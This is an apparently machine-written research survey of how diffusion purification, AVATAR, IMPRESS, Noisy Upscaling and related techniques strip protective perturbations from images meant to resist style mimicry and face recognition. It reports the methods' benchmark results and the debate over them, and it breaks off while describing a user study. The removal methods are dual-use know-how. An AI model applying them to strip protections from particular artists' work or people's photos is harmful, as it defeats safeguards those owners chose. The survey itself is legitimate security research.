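# Removing protective image perturbations and unlearnable-example noise with diffusion models

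## How protective perturbations and diffusion purification work

A protective perturbation is a small, optimised change that an image's owner makes to its pixels before publishing it, so that AI models that train on the image or edit it perform badly. The picture looks much the same to a person. Fawkes, an early tool for protecting photographs of faces, appeared in 2020. In 2023 several groups released similar tools for artists, many of whom feared that image generators would copy their styles and take their customers. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that the artists' tools had been downloaded more than a million times.

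Diffusion purification is a method for removing such changes. It adds random noise to an image and then cleans the image with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise from pictures step by step. Researchers first developed it to defend image classifiers and later used it against protected images.

Papers in this field disagree about which side is the attacker. Hönig and colleagues point out that Glaze's makers call style copying the attack and their tool the defence, while the makers of Mist and Anti-DreamBooth call their own perturbations attacks. To avoid confusion, this report calls whoever perturbs images before publishing them the protector, and whoever tries to undo the perturbation the remover. The protector works within a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the image may change. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value rise or fall by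 at most 8/255 of the full brightness range.

### Unlearnable examples

Some protections target classifiers, the models that sort images into categories or match faces to names. An unlearnable example is a training image perturbed so that a classifier trained on such images performs poorly on clean ones. The image keeps its correct label, and a person would still label it correctly. Researchers also call this technique an availability attack because it makes data unavailable for learning.

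Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, write the protector's goal as an optimisation on two levels. With x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation, ε for the budget and L for the classifier's error, the protector looks for

the δ that maximises the average of L(f(x), y) on clean images, where f is the classifier that minimises the sum of L(f(x + δ), y) on the perturbed training images, and |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel.

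The inner level represents an ordinary trainer fitting the classifier to the available images. The outer level chooses the perturbations δ so that the trained classifier fails on clean images. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, because each candidate change to δ would require retraining the network. Protectors therefore approximate it, for instance by alternating between a few training steps on a surrogate classifier and a few updates to the perturbations.

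Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, replaced the goal with an easier one, choosing perturbations that lower the training error so that both levels minimise the same quantity. A network learns by correcting its errors, so if the perturbation already brings the error on an image close to zero, the network learns little from that image. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, a standard network trained on clean images classified 94.8% of clean test images correctly. The same network trained on images perturbed with a budget of 8/255 classified 19.9% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

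Oddly, the opposite recipe works too. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used perturbations of the familiar adversarial kind, which push a trained classifier towards a wrong answer, and put them into the training set. In a face-recognition test at 8/255 they cut accuracy on the protected people to 8%, half of what the method of Huang and colleagues left. (Huang's group had tried error-raising noise image by image and found that it did not stop learning, so the two papers conflict here.)

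Perturbations that lower the error and perturbations that raise it have the same effect because both act as a shortcut, a faint pattern that reveals the label and is much easier to learn than the shape of a cat or a lorry. The network learns this pattern, which is missing from clean images. Yu and colleagues gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, on the perturbations alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on four of the five sets they tested and 91.5% on the fifth, but only 49.9% on the clean images. To check that shortcuts are enough on their own, they generated easily separable random patterns without optimising them against any network. These protected data about as well as the more elaborate methods, and took seconds to make for the large ImageNet dataset instead of dozens of hours.

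On the shortcut account, the content of the picture is still there under the protective pattern, so anyone who removes the pattern recovers a usable training set. By 2022, adversarial training was already a partial way around the protection. The trainer keeps perturbing the images during training so that the network cannot rely on faint patterns. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reported that this defeated error-minimising noise, and proposed a stronger noise optimised against adversarial training.

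### Protections against image generators

Most work on protecting art from image generators concerns Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this type of model. A latent diffusion model has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers called a latent representation, and a decoder, which turns the array back into a picture. During training, the system adds a random amount of noise to the latent representation, and a third component, the denoiser, predicts that noise from the noisy array and a text description. The training error is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to remove the noise in steps, and decodes the result.

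To mimic an artist's style, people usually fine-tune a diffusion model, which means training it further on a small set of the artist's images. Protective perturbations can target the model's encoder or its denoiser.

Glaze goes for the encoder. According to *Glaze* (2023), earlier tools for hiding faces failed on art because they shifted every feature of an image at once and wasted the budget on objects and layout. Glaze spends it on style. The program first picks a target style T that lies at a moderate distance from the artist's own, say that of Van Gogh. It then makes a version of the artwork x in that style with an existing style-transfer model, written Ω(x, T), which keeps the subject and composition. Finally it searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

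‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0).

Φ is the encoder. The left-hand term moves the artwork's encoding towards that of a restyled copy, and because the two images share their content, most of the change is in style. The right-hand term is a penalty, weighted by α, that applies only when the perceptual difference between the original and altered images exceeds the budget p. This difference is measured with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Glaze's designers set p at 0.05 after surveying 1,156 artists, more than 92% of whom would have posted images altered to that degree. In their tests with Stable Diffusion, artists judged the protection successful in about 93% of ratings, compared with under 5% when the mimicry used unprotected art.

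*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) also steers the encoder, but towards one fixed picture. It minimises the distance between the encoded artwork and the encoding of an unrelated target image, such as a dense pattern made of the word "MIST", with a budget of 17/255 per pixel. Liang and Wu noticed that high-contrast targets gave stronger protection. The default "fused" mode adds a second term that raises the denoiser's error, but Hönig's group later tested the encoder-only mode. Attacking the encoder is attractive because, as Liang and Wu observe, most fine-tuning methods leave it unchanged, so the protector can optimise against the same component that the mimic will use.

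*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) targets the denoiser. It is meant to prevent people from generating fake photographs of a particular person with DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that ties a rare word to a face using a handful of photographs. Its objective has the same two levels as that of unlearnable examples: choose perturbations within a budget so that a denoiser fine-tuned on the perturbed photographs has a high prediction error on the clean ones. A perturbation computed against the original denoiser would fail because fine-tuning changes the denoiser. The method therefore simulates fine-tuning as it computes the perturbations. It trains a copy of a stand-in model on clean photographs of the person, uses the copy to find perturbations that raise the denoising error, trains the stand-in on the perturbed photographs, and repeats the cycle.

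When each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 (a different measure from Glaze's perceptual 0.05), a face detector found no face in 63% of the images generated after this treatment, compared with 7% without protection. Ordinary JPEG compression of the protected photographs at quality 30 reduced that figure to 8% and raised similarity to the real person almost to the unprotected level. Van Le and colleagues say that such processing "slightly weakens the defense", citing a general image-quality score that stayed poor. But judging by the face-detection and similarity results, the loss of protection looks much larger for someone worried about being recognisable in a fake picture.

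### Adding noise and taking it away

The diffusion model that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made popular has a forward process, which turns a picture into noise, and a reverse process, which turns noise into a picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, ran the forward process only part of the way and then reversed it. They called the method DiffPure. To bring an image x to noise level t, it computes

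xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The image fades as the noise comes up. The model then walks back from step t to step 0. At each step it estimates which direction leads from the noisy image towards more probable images, moves a little that way, and adds a small dose of fresh noise. What comes out resembles the input, but the model has redrawn the fine detail from what it knows of natural pictures.

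*The Uncanny Valley* (2024) attributes the standard linear schedule to Ho's group. In this schedule, the noise variance added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. *Physical-State-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Full-Waveform Inversion* (2026) gives a continuous version in which aₜ = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), with t running from 0 to 1. At step 100, for example, t = 0.1 and aₜ ≈ 0.90, so the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. That is about five times the size of a perturbation of 8/255, which measures 0.063 on the same scale.

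That ratio applies to a single pixel value, so it overstates how well the noise hides a perturbation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a perturbation can form a pattern across all of them. Someone who knew the pattern could combine the evidence from every value and detect it at about ten standard deviations above the noise. Noise alone therefore does not erase a perturbation. Denoising must also help remove it, which it does by rebuilding the picture from likely image content, and a protective pattern is unlikely to be part of that.

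Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first shows that the distributions of clean and perturbed images can only move closer together as the noise increases. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Two of the bound's three terms grow with the amount of noise, and the third is the size of the perturbation. The bound therefore limits the damage that purification can do but doesn't prove that the perturbation disappears, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

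Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes this trade-off. On CIFAR-10, increasing the noise level from t = 0.075 to t = 0.1 raised a classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 91.0% to 89.0%. Larger perturbations need more noise. For face photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, Nie's group raised the level to t = 0.5, where by the formula above the picture keeps 28% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. A classifier still correctly classified about 94% of the purified faces as wearing glasses or not, but glasses are a coarse feature. A remover who wants to preserve a painter's brushwork or a person's exact likeness can add less noise, because those details are as fine as the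 perturbation.

### Who moves last

In its original role, DiffPure protects a deployed classifier. The operator chooses a purifier first, and the attacker can then study the system and design perturbations to survive purification. Nie and colleagues therefore tested DiffPure against attacks that compute gradients back through the whole denoising process. *DiffAttack* (2023) later presented attacks tailored to diffusion purification and reported that they succeeded.

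Purifying published images reverses the order in which the two sides act. The protector must fix the perturbation before publishing the image, and the remover chooses the purifier, noise level and model afterwards. The protector can prepare for existing purifiers but not for later ones. DiffPure's slowness, which Nie's group name as a main limitation, also matters less here because the remover cleans each image only once, before training. Following this reasoning, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) applied diffusion purification to unlearnable examples in *The Devil's Advocate*.

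The general argument predates its use with diffusion models. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made it about Fawkes and LowKey, tools that perturb photographs so that a face-recognition system trained on them later fails to recognise the person. Earlier work had treated this as a game with one round, but the paper described a game with many, in which the trainer keeps every photograph ever collected and may apply any new technique to the old ones. A perturbation must then defeat all future models for as long as the face stays recognisable, while the trainer needs to succeed only once.

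Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways a trainer could defeat the protection tools. An adaptive trainer obtains the public tool, runs it on a collection of other people's faces, and teaches the recogniser to treat the perturbed and clean versions of a face alike. The tools had produced error rates of 55 to 77% against an ordinary recogniser, compared with 8% for unprotected users, but against the adapted one protected users fared no better than anyone else. An "oblivious" trainer knows nothing of the tools and waits for better recognition models. Fawkes, released in July 2020, did not work against a model published in March 2021. LowKey worked against that model but failed against one built on CLIP, OpenAI's general image model. Updating the tool did not protect earlier uploads either. The new version of Fawkes completely fooled one recogniser when used on its own, but when half of a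 person's photographs carried the old perturbation and half the new one, that recogniser's error rate was only 6%. They concluded that no arms race is possible, since the protector cannot change a picture that someone has already copied, and called for legislation instead.

They suggested that a tool might hinder the adaptive trainer by giving each user a secret random element, since training on one user's perturbations might then not help against another's. Nobody had built such a tool, and it would not stop a trainer who waits.

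*Glaze* tested a version of the adaptive strategy on art by training the generator's encoder to resist its perturbations, and artists still rated the protection successful in more than 88% of cases. The paper explains that a face recogniser gives a yes-or-no answer, which a weakened perturbation often fails to change, whereas even a weak perturbation leaves visible traces in a generated picture, and a forger needs good pictures. Styles also change more than faces do, and over 81% of the artists surveyed said that theirs had changed during their career. These differences affect how much a remover must achieve, but they don't change the order of moves. The test also covered only retraining, which greatly reduced the generator's picture quality. Purification leaves the generator alone and cleans the artwork before training starts. Hönig and colleagues did this with DiffPure and with Noisy Upscaling,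 which adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a diffusion model.

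## Purifying unlearnable examples: AVATAR and its successors

Dolatabadi and colleagues, who developed AVATAR to purify unlearnable examples, imagined a company that scrapes labelled photographs from social media to train a face recogniser. The company has no unprotected copies of a user's photographs, but it has a diffusion model that has already learned what faces look like in general. It purifies every photograph, so it doesn't need to know which protection tool the user chose or which photographs carry a perturbation.

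The remover purifies each training image as in DiffPure, stores the result with its original label, and then trains a classifier on the stored images as usual. Any number of networks can be trained on the same purified dataset, whereas adversarial training, the strongest earlier countermeasure, must be repeated for each network.

The main choice is how much noise to add. On CIFAR-10 the group tried adding noise up to diffusion steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 with four network designs. Step 100 worked consistently across all four, so they used it for most of their tests. To choose a step for a different diffusion model, they suggest purifying a few clean images and checking how closely the results match the originals. At step 100 the match on CIFAR-10 was 22.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 19/255 per pixel value. The purifier therefore changes a picture more than twice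 as much as a protector with a budget of 8/255. The picture remains useful for training because the purifier's errors, unlike the protector's pattern, don't reveal the label.

### What AVATAR recovers

A standard network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.5% of test images correctly. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data protected by each of seven methods, accuracy fell to between 8% and 25%. Purifying the data with AVATAR before training raised it to between 86% and 92%. JPEG compression, which takes far less computation, raised it to between 69% and 85%. Converting the images to grayscale worked slightly better than AVATAR against error-minimising noise (92.1% versus 91.0%), but accuracy on data with adversarial poisons was only 9.6%. Someone who doesn't know which protection was used would therefore do better with AVATAR.

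Purification has a cost of its own. When the group purified clean images and trained on those, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 90.2%. Most of the gap between AVATAR's results and clean training is therefore probably damage from the purifier, with little protection left over. (Oddly, three of the seven protected datasets gave slightly better results after purification than the clean one did.)

The gap between clean training and training on AVATAR-purified data is larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, clean training gave 75.0% accuracy and AVATAR gave between 58.5% and 65.7%. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, which has larger pictures, clean training gave 80.1%. AVATAR raised accuracy from 1.8% to 72.8% for error-minimising noise and from 9.1% to 76.5% for adversarial poisons, but only from 13.3% to 39.8% for the robust version of error-minimising noise. With a wider network, accuracy on the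 robust version was 29.9% after AVATAR. This is the clearest case of a protection partly surviving AVATAR, and the paper gives no reason for it.

In one case on the same dataset, AVATAR lowered accuracy on the protected data, from 74.7% to 71.1%. The protection was NTGA, which is based on the theory of very wide networks. It had barely worked even before purification, perhaps partly because the group lacked the graphics memory to run its stronger version. Purifying all data will therefore sometimes reduce accuracy on data that did not need it.

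The diffusion model in the main CIFAR-10 test had learned from the unprotected CIFAR-10 images, an advantage that a real scraper would lack. Several further experiments suggest that this mattered little:

- With separate sets of images for training the diffusion model and for making the unlearnable examples, the results did not change.
- A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 recovered 79.5% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10.
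- A ready-made model trained on small ImageNet pictures recovered 83.0% to 90.6%, within three points of the matching model in every case. On photographs of house numbers it beat the matching model against five protections out of six.

The group also trained a diffusion model entirely on CIFAR-10 images carrying adversarial poisons. This model still recovered 60% to 76% from the other six protections, but only 35.1% from the adversarial poisons. Protectors could in principle weaken diffusion models this way, but they would have to perturb nearly every picture on the web.

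The closest test to the scraping scenario used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,572 people. Dolatabadi and colleagues protected the photographs of fifty randomly chosen people with one of four methods at a budget of 16/255 and left everyone else's clean. AVATAR's diffusion model was trained on a different set of faces and worked at a different image size. AVATAR restored recognition of the fifty people against three of the methods but failed against the fourth, the easily separable random patterns of Yu's group. At this budget those patterns form large patches that anyone can see, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that people would not want to post such photographs. They also mention the mismatched diffusion model as a possible cause of the failure.

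### What the theorem proves

The AVATAR paper goes beyond its experimental results to conclude that "protecting personal data using imperceptible perturbations is not possible", although a later passage says only that it might not be. The paper supports this conclusion with a theorem about how close a purified image comes to the clean original.

Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation, d the number of pixel values, and βₜ the variance of the noise added at step t. Let Δ be the average squared distance between a clean image and its own purified version, and μ any positive constant. If the remover can choose a step t such that

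2 log[(2‖δ‖² + 4d) / (μΔ)] ≤ t·βₜ ≤ μΔ / (4d),

then the average squared distance between the purified protected image and x is at most 2(μ + 1)Δ.

The proof compares two runs of the denoiser, one starting from the noised clean image and the other from the noised protected image. Their starting points differ by the perturbation and by two independent draws of noise, so the average squared distance between them is at most ‖δ‖² + 2d. Each denoising step shrinks this distance but adds fresh noise to both runs. The left-hand inequality ensures that the starting distance shrinks enough, and the right-hand one limits the fresh noise.

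Dolatabadi and colleagues read the left-hand inequality as a dilemma for the protector, because a larger ‖δ‖ forces the remover to add more noise, which spoils the picture, but also makes the perturbation visible. The required noise does grow with ‖δ‖, but only slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so 4d is 12,288. With a budget of 8/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1, 2‖δ‖² is at most about 6. (It is about 24 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use.) Removing the perturbation would reduce 4d + 2‖δ‖² from 12,294 to 12,288 and lower the required t·βₜ by about 0.001. For comparison, t·βₜ is about 0.21 at step 100 of the standard schedule.

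The bound on the result is also too loose to be useful. Both inequalities can hold only if μΔ is at least about 8,640, and the theorem then guarantees a squared distance of no more than about 17,300. The largest possible squared distance between two CIFAR-10 images, one all black and the other all white, is only 3,072 on the first scale and 12,288 on the second. The purifier could therefore return a picture of something else and still satisfy the bound.

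A tighter bound would not settle the question either, because distance from the original does not reliably indicate whether a protection still works. A protected image lies within a squared distance of about 3 from the clean one, while a purified clean image lies about 17 away, according to the paper's reconstruction figures. Yet a classifier trained on the purified images reaches 90% accuracy, and one trained on the protected images reaches 25% or less. A theorem about when purification succeeds also cannot show that every faint perturbation must fail.

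The experiments give the dilemma some support. When the group raised the perturbation budget in stages from 4/255 to 32/255, AVATAR recovered less and the patterns became plainly visible. But a perturbation's shape also matters. In the WebFace test, all four protections had the same limit of 16/255, and only the one with large patches survived. Noise at step 100 hides fine detail but not coarse structure, so a protector might gain more from changing the pattern than from making it stronger.

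### LE-JCDP and D-VAE

Two later methods tried to recover more of the lost accuracy. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang et al., 2023) introduced LE-JCDP, which also purifies images with a diffusion model, but first fine-tunes the model on extra clean images and then constrains the denoising to improve the output quality. D-VAE (2024) replaces the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a compact code and rebuilds it. D-VAE limits how much information the code can carry in order to separate the perturbation from the picture, and it can learn to do so from the protected images alone.

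*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods, under the same conditions, with its own remover, which learns from pairs of protected and unprotected images. Training on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 94.0% accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the nine protections tested.

| Protection | No treatment | Adversarial training | D-VAE | AVATAR | LE-JCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
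| Error-minimising noise | 23.8 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 21.0 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| Adversarial poisons | 9.5 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Separable random patterns | 13.9 | 83.5 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 13.7 | 9.6 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 58.6 |

The AVATAR scores are close to the original ones, which is reassuring because a different group produced them. LE-JCDP beat AVATAR on eight of the nine protections, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Some of that lead may come from extra data, since Wang and colleagues report that LE-JCDP fine-tunes its diffusion model on the test set, the same images used to score the classifier. D-VAE used no extra data and still came within a few points of AVATAR in most cases.

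The exception is the one-pixel shortcut, which alters a single pixel in each image. Against it, LE-JCDP recovered only 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 39.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with AVATAR's 60.7% on CIFAR-100. Perhaps the constraints that preserve image quality also preserve the altered pixel. Adversarial training did no better than guessing, since it prepares a network for small changes spread over the whole image.

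This case also shows that the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how easily it can be removed. Changing all three colour values of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives ‖δ‖² = 3, almost exactly the same as changing every pixel by 8/255. LE-JCDP easily removes the change spread over every pixel but often misses the single-pixel one.

The same paper helps explain AVATAR's failure with faces. It tested DiffPure, using a diffusion model trained on celebrity photographs, on pictures of a hundred people from WebFace. For data protected with separable patterns, the best of four noise levels raised accuracy from 2.3% to 78.0%, compared with 87.8% for unprotected data. A diffusion model trained on other faces can therefore remove much of this protection, so AVATAR's failure is more likely due to the visible patches, or to the single noise level it used, than to the mismatched model.

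### Protections meant to survive purification

A diffusion purifier redraws features that would be unlikely in a natural picture, so protectors can respond by making changes that look natural. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a picture as a list of 512 numbers describing its overall content and a noise-like code holding the fine detail. A diffusion model rebuilds the picture from both.

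DiffUE perturbs the 512 numbers and leaves the detail code unchanged. It aims for a training error close to zero, as Huang's group did with error-minimising noise. The program alternates between training a surrogate classifier and adjusting the numbers in ten small steps, until the surrogate classifies more than 99% of the training images correctly. The rebuilt picture may have slightly different lighting or tone. The protector can also steer the change towards a chosen attribute, such as a smile on a face.

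Meerza and colleagues tested DiffUE on four datasets and report that it resists purification (citing LE-JCDP), adversarial training, grayscale conversion and compression. The result is plausible, since a smile or a warmer light is not the kind of noise a purifier removes. But the comparison is an easy one for DiffUE, because the baselines are error-minimising noise and two hardened versions of it that were designed to resist adversarial training rather than purification.

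Earlier protections added a faint pattern to the original photograph, but with DiffUE the owner publishes a regenerated one that may differ visibly. Someone who already uses filters on holiday photos might accept this, but a photographer or a hospital would probably object. Someone trying to remove the protection may also be able to learn how to reverse it if they can run DiffUE on other pictures, as BridgePure does with other protections.

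### Ways round the protection without a purifier

Trainers may not need to clean the images if they start from a pre-trained network. Earlier tests of unlearnable examples nearly always started from random weights, but in practice many people fine-tune a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10. With error-minimising noise, a network trained from scratch reached only 16.4% accuracy, but the pre-trained one reached 61.8%, against 84.1% on clean data. With a protection designed to transfer between training methods, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 82.7%, so almost no protection remained. Only one of the six protections they tested, GUE, kept this network below 50%, and it failed against two of the three other pre-trained networks.

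To check that pre-training was responsible, they replaced the pre-trained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. A network that can already recognise features such as fur and wheels relies less on shortcuts.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that the first layers of a pre-trained network matter most. Freezing them during fine-tuning raised accuracy under one protection from 13.9% to 79.3%. These layers respond mainly to the smooth, large-scale structure of natural images, while the perturbations have relatively more of their energy in fine detail, so the frozen layers pass on little of the pattern. A diffusion purifier works similarly, since it also uses earlier training on ordinary images to suppress a pattern that doesn't belong in them.

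Both groups offer new protections. BAIT, from Li's group, makes the added pattern influence the network more than the picture does. A surrogate network first learns in the normal way that a cat with the cat pattern is a cat. The program then adjusts the patterns until the network classifies a cat with the lorry pattern as a lorry. BAIT held the pre-trained network to 14.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other group's method matches the perturbation to the statistics of natural images in the early layers. With frozen ImageNet layers, it held accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 46.9% for the best of seven rival methods.

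Neither result is strong evidence about purification. Li and colleagues tested BAIT against common image augmentations and JPEG compression. Accuracy stayed below 28% down to a JPEG quality of 20, but at quality 10 it rose to 68.1%, close to the 74.0% that clean images gave after the same compression. Compression that heavy visibly degrades the images, but a classifier can still learn from them. A diffusion purifier usually damages images less, so it is the obvious next test.

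Removers can also distort the images during training so that the shortcut stops working. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) use a program to learn which combinations of up to 18 ordinary operations, such as shearing and blurring, most disrupt a network that relies on the shortcut. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, this recovered 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for random combinations of the same operations. AVATAR does about ten points better against that noise. The learned combinations also transferred badly, and random combinations worked better against two other protections.

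Some people train models for tasks other than classification. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that unlearnable examples did little harm to models trained for tasks such as dividing a scene into its parts. A pattern that reveals the label "cat" doesn't give a model a shortcut to finding the cat's outline.

Protectors have no guarantee that covers methods they haven't tested. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, and describe unlearnable examples as often fragile under common training methods. A recent line of work certifies an upper limit on the accuracy a trainer can reach with protected data. But the limit applies only to models whose parameters lie in a specified region, and it may be well below what a trainer can achieve. The protector also doesn't control the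 training, so a trainer who purifies the images first may end up with a model outside that region.

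## Breaking Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and the reply of Glaze's authors

Protections for art are harder to test than unlearnable examples. Unlearnable examples are tested by a classifier's accuracy, which anyone can recompute, but people may disagree about whether a generated picture passes for a particular painter's work. Much of the argument between Glaze's makers and the researchers who broke it has therefore been about who should judge the pictures and whose art the test should include.

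### IMPRESS

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first remover aimed at style protections. It exploits a side effect of misleading the encoder, which is that Stable Diffusion reproduces the protected image less accurately. Without a text prompt, the model returns an ordinary painting nearly unchanged. Glaze moves a painting's encoding towards that of a copy in another style, so the model returns something closer to the copy. In one example, a Glazed Monet came back looking more like a Cubist picture.

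IMPRESS looks for a picture that stays close to the protected one but survives this round trip. With xₚ for the protected picture, Φ for the encoder and D for the decoder, it searches for the picture z that minimises

‖z − D(Φ(z))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(z, xₚ) − p, 0).

The left-hand term measures how much the picture changes when the model encodes and decodes it. The right-hand term is the same kind of perceptual penalty that Glaze uses. Gradient descent starts from the protected picture plus a little Gaussian noise. Cao and colleagues left out the noising and denoising steps because optimising through them would be too difficult. IMPRESS therefore uses a diffusion model's encoder and decoder but, unlike DiffPure, doesn't redraw the picture.

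They wrote their own version of Glaze from its published description and tested it on paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection. For each artist, they fine-tuned a latent diffusion model on 24 works and generated new pictures in that style. A classifier built on CLIP then ranked the likely genres of each picture, and the mimicry counted as a success if the artist's genre was in the top three. The success rate was 90.8% with unprotected art, 42.5% with Glazed art and 87.0% with Glazed art treated by IMPRESS. With a second classifier, IMPRESS raised the rate from 42.9% to 82.3%. Heavy JPEG compression, or shrinking and re-enlarging the pictures, raised it to about 68%, but Gaussian noise alone didn't help.

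IMPRESS had less of an advantage against PhotoGuard, a tool meant to stop people from editing photographs with AI. Cao and colleagues compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the clean originals. On one common similarity score, JPEG compression did slightly better than IMPRESS (0.52 versus 0.49), and both improved on the 0.41 scored with no treatment.

They also tried to make a version of Glaze that would withstand IMPRESS, by adding a penalty for pictures that change on the round trip through the encoder and decoder. With the penalty at its most effective weight, IMPRESS still restored mimicry's success rate to 81.9%. With a very large weight, the protection itself stopped working, and mimicry succeeded 77.1% of the time without IMPRESS. Disguising a picture's style from the encoder conflicts with keeping the picture unchanged on the round trip. If the encoder encodes a Monet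 as a Cubist picture, the decoder will tend to produce a Cubist picture.

Glaze's makers ran the IMPRESS code themselves. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, raised three objections:

- IMPRESS had little effect for artists who are not already famous. Stable Diffusion knows Monet and Van Gogh before any fine-tuning, so it needs little help to imitate them. When the team tried the work of two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the mimicry contained many visible artefacts. The method also did badly on two historical painters with smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin.
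- The classifier scores were unreliable. A very bad Cubist painting still counts as Cubist, so a score based on genre misses the loss of quality that would make a forgery useless.
- IMPRESS damaged clean art. It blurred unprotected paintings and removed their texture, which also harmed mimicry based on them.

The criticism of the scores is convincing, and it applies to both classifiers that Cao and colleagues used. It also applies to some of the evidence for Glaze, since its designers used the CLIP measure themselves until October 2023. The evidence for the other two objections is weaker, consisting of sample pictures with no ratings and only four artists in the mimicry tests. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a better test would be hard to run, because ordinary crowd workers often lack the expertise to judge mimicry and professional artists can be too expensive to hire.

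### Four ways to remove the protection

In June 2024 Hönig and colleagues released a study designed to avoid several of these problems, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They first noticed that Glaze was weaker than its designers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. The two groups compared their code and found small differences between their fine-tuning scripts. Hönig and colleagues had used a standard script from the internet that was not written to defeat Glaze. The different script was enough to weaken the protection markedly, and artists cannot control which script a mimic uses.

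They then tested four methods of removal.

**Gaussian noising** adds a small amount of random noise to each protected picture before fine-tuning. It takes almost no computation, but the noise stays in the training pictures.

For **DiffPure**, Hönig and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL as the purifier, a larger model than the one used for mimicry. A different model makes sense because a perturbation optimised to mislead the mimicry model might also mislead a purifier that shares its encoder. Mist's designers had already tested Mist against DiffPure, but with an older, low-resolution purifier. Hönig and colleagues got considerably better results with the newer one.

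**Noisy Upscaling** adds Gaussian noise to the picture, then passes it through the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. Glaze's designers had tested a similar method, which compressed the picture with JPEG before upscaling it, and found that their protection still worked.

The choice of damage matters because the upscaler was trained to turn pictures with added Gaussian noise into clean, larger versions. If it receives a Glazed picture as it is, it can treat the perturbation as part of the picture and preserve it. JPEG compression weakens the perturbation but introduces artefacts, which the upscaler magnifies. Gaussian noise masks much of the perturbation, and the upscaler then replaces the noisy detail with its prediction of what belongs there.

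**IMPRESS++** extends IMPRESS by changing the quantity that the search minimises and adding denoising and negative prompting, in which the user tells the generator what to avoid. Unlike the other three methods, it needs access to the mimicry model's internals. Hönig and colleagues included it to test whether the added complexity would help.

### The user study

They chose ten artists with varied styles, five historical and five contemporary. The contemporary artists were unlikely to feature heavily in the generator's training data, which addresses the main objection to the IMPRESS tests. The researchers protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, applied one of the four removal methods, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. The fine-tuned model produced a picture for each of ten prompts. For a baseline, which they call naive mimicry, they fine-tuned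 on the protected pictures without applying a removal method.

Crowd workers compared each generated picture with one made from the same prompt by a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work. They judged which picture was of higher quality and which better matched the artist's style, with five people voting on each comparison. The mimicry success rate is the share of votes for the picture made from protected art. A rate of 50% means voters could not tell the two apart, and a rate near 0% means the protection worked almost perfectly.

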